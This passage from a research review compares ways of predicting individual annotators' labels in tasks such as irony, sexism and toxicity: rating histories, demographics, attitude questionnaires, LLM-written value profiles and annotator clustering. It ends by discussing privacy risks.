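Reducing the history to one example raised the error more than removing demographics did on every dataset. On irony, the error rose by 0.016, compared with 0.006 when demographics were removed, and on paraphrase it rose by 0.097, compared with 0.003. The paraphrase error nearly doubled even though the prompt also contained the annotator's ID and the model had trained on hundreds of labels from each of the four annotators, so the model relied more on the examples in the prompt than on what it had learned about each ID. As with the removal of demographics, part of the increase may come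 from the unfamiliar form of the prompt.

The gain from rating history is also small for irony, where Ignatev and colleagues' system tied in the official ranking with McMaster's demographic model and the most-frequent-label baseline. On sarcasm, their system did significantly better than McMaster's (0.172 against 0.213, lower is better), but the two systems use such different language models that the improvement can't be attributed entirely to rating history.

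The choice of examples made little difference. Choosing texts similar to the new one worked slightly better on irony, and matching the person's usual mix of labels worked slightly better on sarcasm. The choice of model mattered far more. With the same prompts, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 had errors of 0.375 to 0.399 on irony, well above the baseline. Ignatev and colleagues attribute these errors to weak support for some of the nine languages.

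They also found that the models reproduced some annotators' rating habits well. One paraphrase annotator used the rating 0 unusually often, and the models reproduced this without predicting 0 for two colleagues who rarely used it. But the models often predicted that everyone would agree on texts that looked straightforward, such as the reply "How old are you?" to someone reminiscing about old Indian coins, which most annotators found ironic.

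Long prompts are also slow to process. Sorensen and Choi needed 23.5 hours on one GPU for the irony test set, or about 4.5 seconds per label, although they had not optimised the program. The prompt held only about 16 of the average irony annotator's 120 training labels.

A small lead for one kind of annotator information may depend on the evaluation measure. In *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025) compared five ways of modelling annotators under the same conditions. The methods' ranking changed with the evaluation measure, and none was consistently best across the four datasets. Leonardelli and colleagues report that representations of labelling style often beat demographics in NLP-ResTeam's tests.

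### Attitudes towards women and authority

Attitudes look promising because annotators' racist beliefs predicted the first ratings that Sap and colleagues collected much better than race did. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) tested whether something similar holds for sexism. They had 43 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom label 1,600 posts and fill in three short questionnaires. The questionnaires measured right-wing authoritarianism, social dominance orientation (support for hierarchies between groups) and hostile neosexism, which includes opposition to policies that improve women's status.

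The regression allowed for lasting differences between individual annotators. Annotators with high authoritarianism scores had about 14 times the odds of labelling a post sexist compared with those with moderate scores. For high social dominance and high neosexism scores, the odds were about 0.18 and 0.21 times those for moderate scores. Men had about 3.2 times the odds of women, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

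The result doesn't establish that attitudes matter more than gender. The corrected p-values differ little, at 0.039 for each of the three attitudes and 0.073 for gender, and gender's effect of 3.2 times the odds would be large if it were real. With 43 people spread over several levels of each scale, a few unusual annotators can also change the estimates. The effect for annotators with very high authoritarianism scores was not significant and was much weaker than for those with high scores.

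Jiang and colleagues then added descriptions of the annotators to language models' prompts. A short description raised the macro F1 of a fine-tuned Flan-T5 from 63.8 to 65.8, a gain about as large as the reported spread of the scores. The same description lowered Llama 3's score from 50.3 to 43.4 and Mistral's from 59.2 to 52.6. Including all the questions and answers in full didn't help consistently either. The descriptions combined attitudes with demographics, so even Flan-T5's gain can't be attributed to attitudes alone. There may also have been little to predict, since the annotators' agreement was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02).

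### Value profiles and how much they reveal about labels

A value profile is a short written list of beliefs and priorities that might explain a person's ratings, such as "high tolerance for offensive language" or "focus on intent rather than impact". In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write these lists from a sample of each annotator's ratings. They then fine-tuned a second model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict each annotator's other ratings from their profile.

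They compared profiles with demographics and earlier labels by measuring usable information. This is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label a person actually chose:

I(R) = average of [ln p(y | x, R) − ln p(y | x)].

Here x is the text, y is the chosen label and R is the information about the annotator. The two probabilities come from separately trained models, one with R and one without. If the probability of the chosen label rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the gain is ln(0.60 / 0.50) ≈ 0.18 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A value of 0 means R didn't help, and a negative value means it made predictions worse. The measure also includes improvements too small to change the predicted label.

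Half of the annotators supplied the training data and the other half supplied the test data, so every test annotator was new to the model. The table shows the usable information in nats for a US opinion survey, a sample of the Kumar toxicity data and the larger DICES set of chatbot conversations. The numbers of earlier labels are maximums because some annotators had fewer.

| Information about the annotator | Opinion survey | Toxicity | Chatbot safety |
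|---|---|---|---|
| All demographics | 0.128 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 1 earlier label | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| 4 earlier labels | 0.081 | 0.047 | 0.066 |
| 8 earlier labels | 0.117 | 0.069 | 0.089 |
| 16 earlier labels | 0.143 | 0.069 | 0.105 |
| Value profile | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Value profile and demographics | 0.158 | 0.059 | 0.070 |

On toxicity and safety, demographics barely helped predict new annotators' labels, even though the "demographics" in the toxicity data included survey answers. Fleisig and colleagues found gains for mostly familiar annotators. The contrast fits the view that much of those gains came from recognising individuals, although the sample here was much smaller, with 864 annotators.

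In the opinion survey, by contrast, demographics carried slightly more information than a value profile, and the two together were more informative than either alone. Most of the demographic information came from politics. Political ideology alone provided 0.091 nats, compared with 0.004 for race and 0.002 each for sex and education.

On these three datasets, a profile keeps 71–76% of the information that the model can extract from all the available labels, so it predicts less well than a long list of those labels, but the annotator can read and correct it. To check that the profiles mean what they appear to mean, Sorensen and colleagues asked Gemini to match pairs of profiles to the predictions they produced, and it was right about 95% of the time. Gemini had also written the profiles, so people might find them less clear than Gemini did.

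The quality of the profile depends heavily on the model that writes it. With profiles from two smaller Gemma models, usable information on chatbot safety fell to −0.015 and −0.038 nats, worse than knowing nothing about the annotator. Several sets of values can also explain the same ratings. For example, a person who rates insults as harmless may believe in free speech or may be used to rude forums. The instructions also allowed the model to speculate.

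### Groups of people who label alike

A model can also group people by how they label. Sorensen and colleagues selected a few value profiles and assigned each annotator to the one that best predicted their known labels. On chatbot safety, four such groups provided 0.093 nats, and they cut across every recorded demographic category. On toxicity, using two groups was slightly worse than using none, but four provided 0.029 nats, about ten times as much as all the demographics.

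In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group annotators by how much their labels agree, without using any description of the annotators. The distance between two annotators is one minus their agreement on the texts both labelled. K-means clustering then sorts the annotators, usually into three groups. Each group votes on a label for every text its members labelled, and a model learns to predict the groups' labels instead of each person's.

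They applied this to 15 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. In the version with a shared text encoder and separate outputs, modelling groups worked better than modelling individual annotators on 11 of the 15, with an average gain in macro F1 of about 7 points. Most of that average comes from three sentiment datasets, where the individual version scored only 25 to 33. Without those three, the average gain is about 1.5 points. Grouping probably helps because the model has more labels to learn from for a group than for a person who labelled only a few texts.

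These scores don't show how well the method predicts individuals, because Belay and colleagues combined the groups' predictions and compared them with the majority label. They also couldn't compare the method with demographics, because the datasets contain only anonymous IDs. The method can only compare annotators who labelled the same texts, which rules out comparing people from different blocks of the EXIST sexism data. Profile-based grouping avoids this problem because it compares each person's labels with a model's predictions.

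### People without a history

A new user has no earlier labels, so demographics may be all that a service has. How soon a history becomes the better source depends on how strongly groups differ and how noisy a single label is. Suppose demographics explain a share r of the lasting differences between people. As in the earlier formula for weighting a person's own labels, n labels explain a share n / (n + λ), where λ is now the noise in one label relative to these differences. The history is therefore better once

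n > λr / (1 − r).

With λ = 4 and r = 2.5%, roughly the share that gender explained for anti-Black posts, n must exceed 0.1, so one label is enough. If demographics explained 72%, as Hu and Collier's broader set of variables did for voting, it would take 11 labels.

The measurements by Sorensen and colleagues follow this pattern. On toxicity and chatbot safety, a single label carried more usable information than the full demographic profile. The one-label result is less certain for chatbot safety, where scores varied more between splits, but the difference is clear with four labels. On the opinion survey, eight labels carried slightly less information than demographics and 16 carried more. It takes about 11 labels to match demographics there, and about five to match political ideology alone. The attributes the paper classes as identity, which exclude politics and religion, together carried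 0.015 nats, less than one label.

Nobody has measured the crossover for irony. Sorensen and Choi compared only two settings, one example and about 16, and always with annotators from the training data, although their system could in principle take a new person's labels as input. All these estimates also assume that the earlier labels come from the same task. Someone's ratings of insults may not help predict what they find ironic.

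For toxicity, a service would learn more from asking a new user to rate a few comments than from asking for their ethnicity. Four ratings provided about 60% of the information that 32 did. Choosing the comments carefully might reduce the number further, because a comment that nearly everyone rates alike reveals little about the person rating it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this but used random texts. However, users would have to read some unpleasant comments before the filter could protect them.

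Some users will refuse to rate anything. An attitude questionnaire could help the service predict their labels because it needs no earlier ratings, but its value for new people is unproven. If the service knows only these users' demographics, they improve its predictions somewhat on political questions. On toxicity and chatbot safety, predicting from the text alone is nearly as good and requires no sensitive data.

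### What histories and attitudes reveal

Replacing demographics with a rating history does not remove sensitive information. In the opinion survey, Sorensen and colleagues grouped people by their value profiles, and one group was almost entirely conservative, although the model that wrote the profiles was not given anyone's politics. Ratings of posts about a religion could reveal a person's faith in the same way. A questionnaire on authoritarianism or feminism measures political views almost directly, so the answers may fall under the GDPR's rules on sensitive data, as ethnicity does.

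Even harmless-looking questions carry some risk of exposing demographics. Jaggi and colleagues could predict gender from survey answers with 63% accuracy and race with 47%. The figure for race is hard to interpret, because always guessing "white" would be right about 74% of the time in the full dataset. They still warn of the risk and recommend looking for questions that improve label prediction without exposing demographics. A service could check its own questions by training a second model to predict religion, politics and ethnicity from the answers of volunteers who have disclosed these traits.
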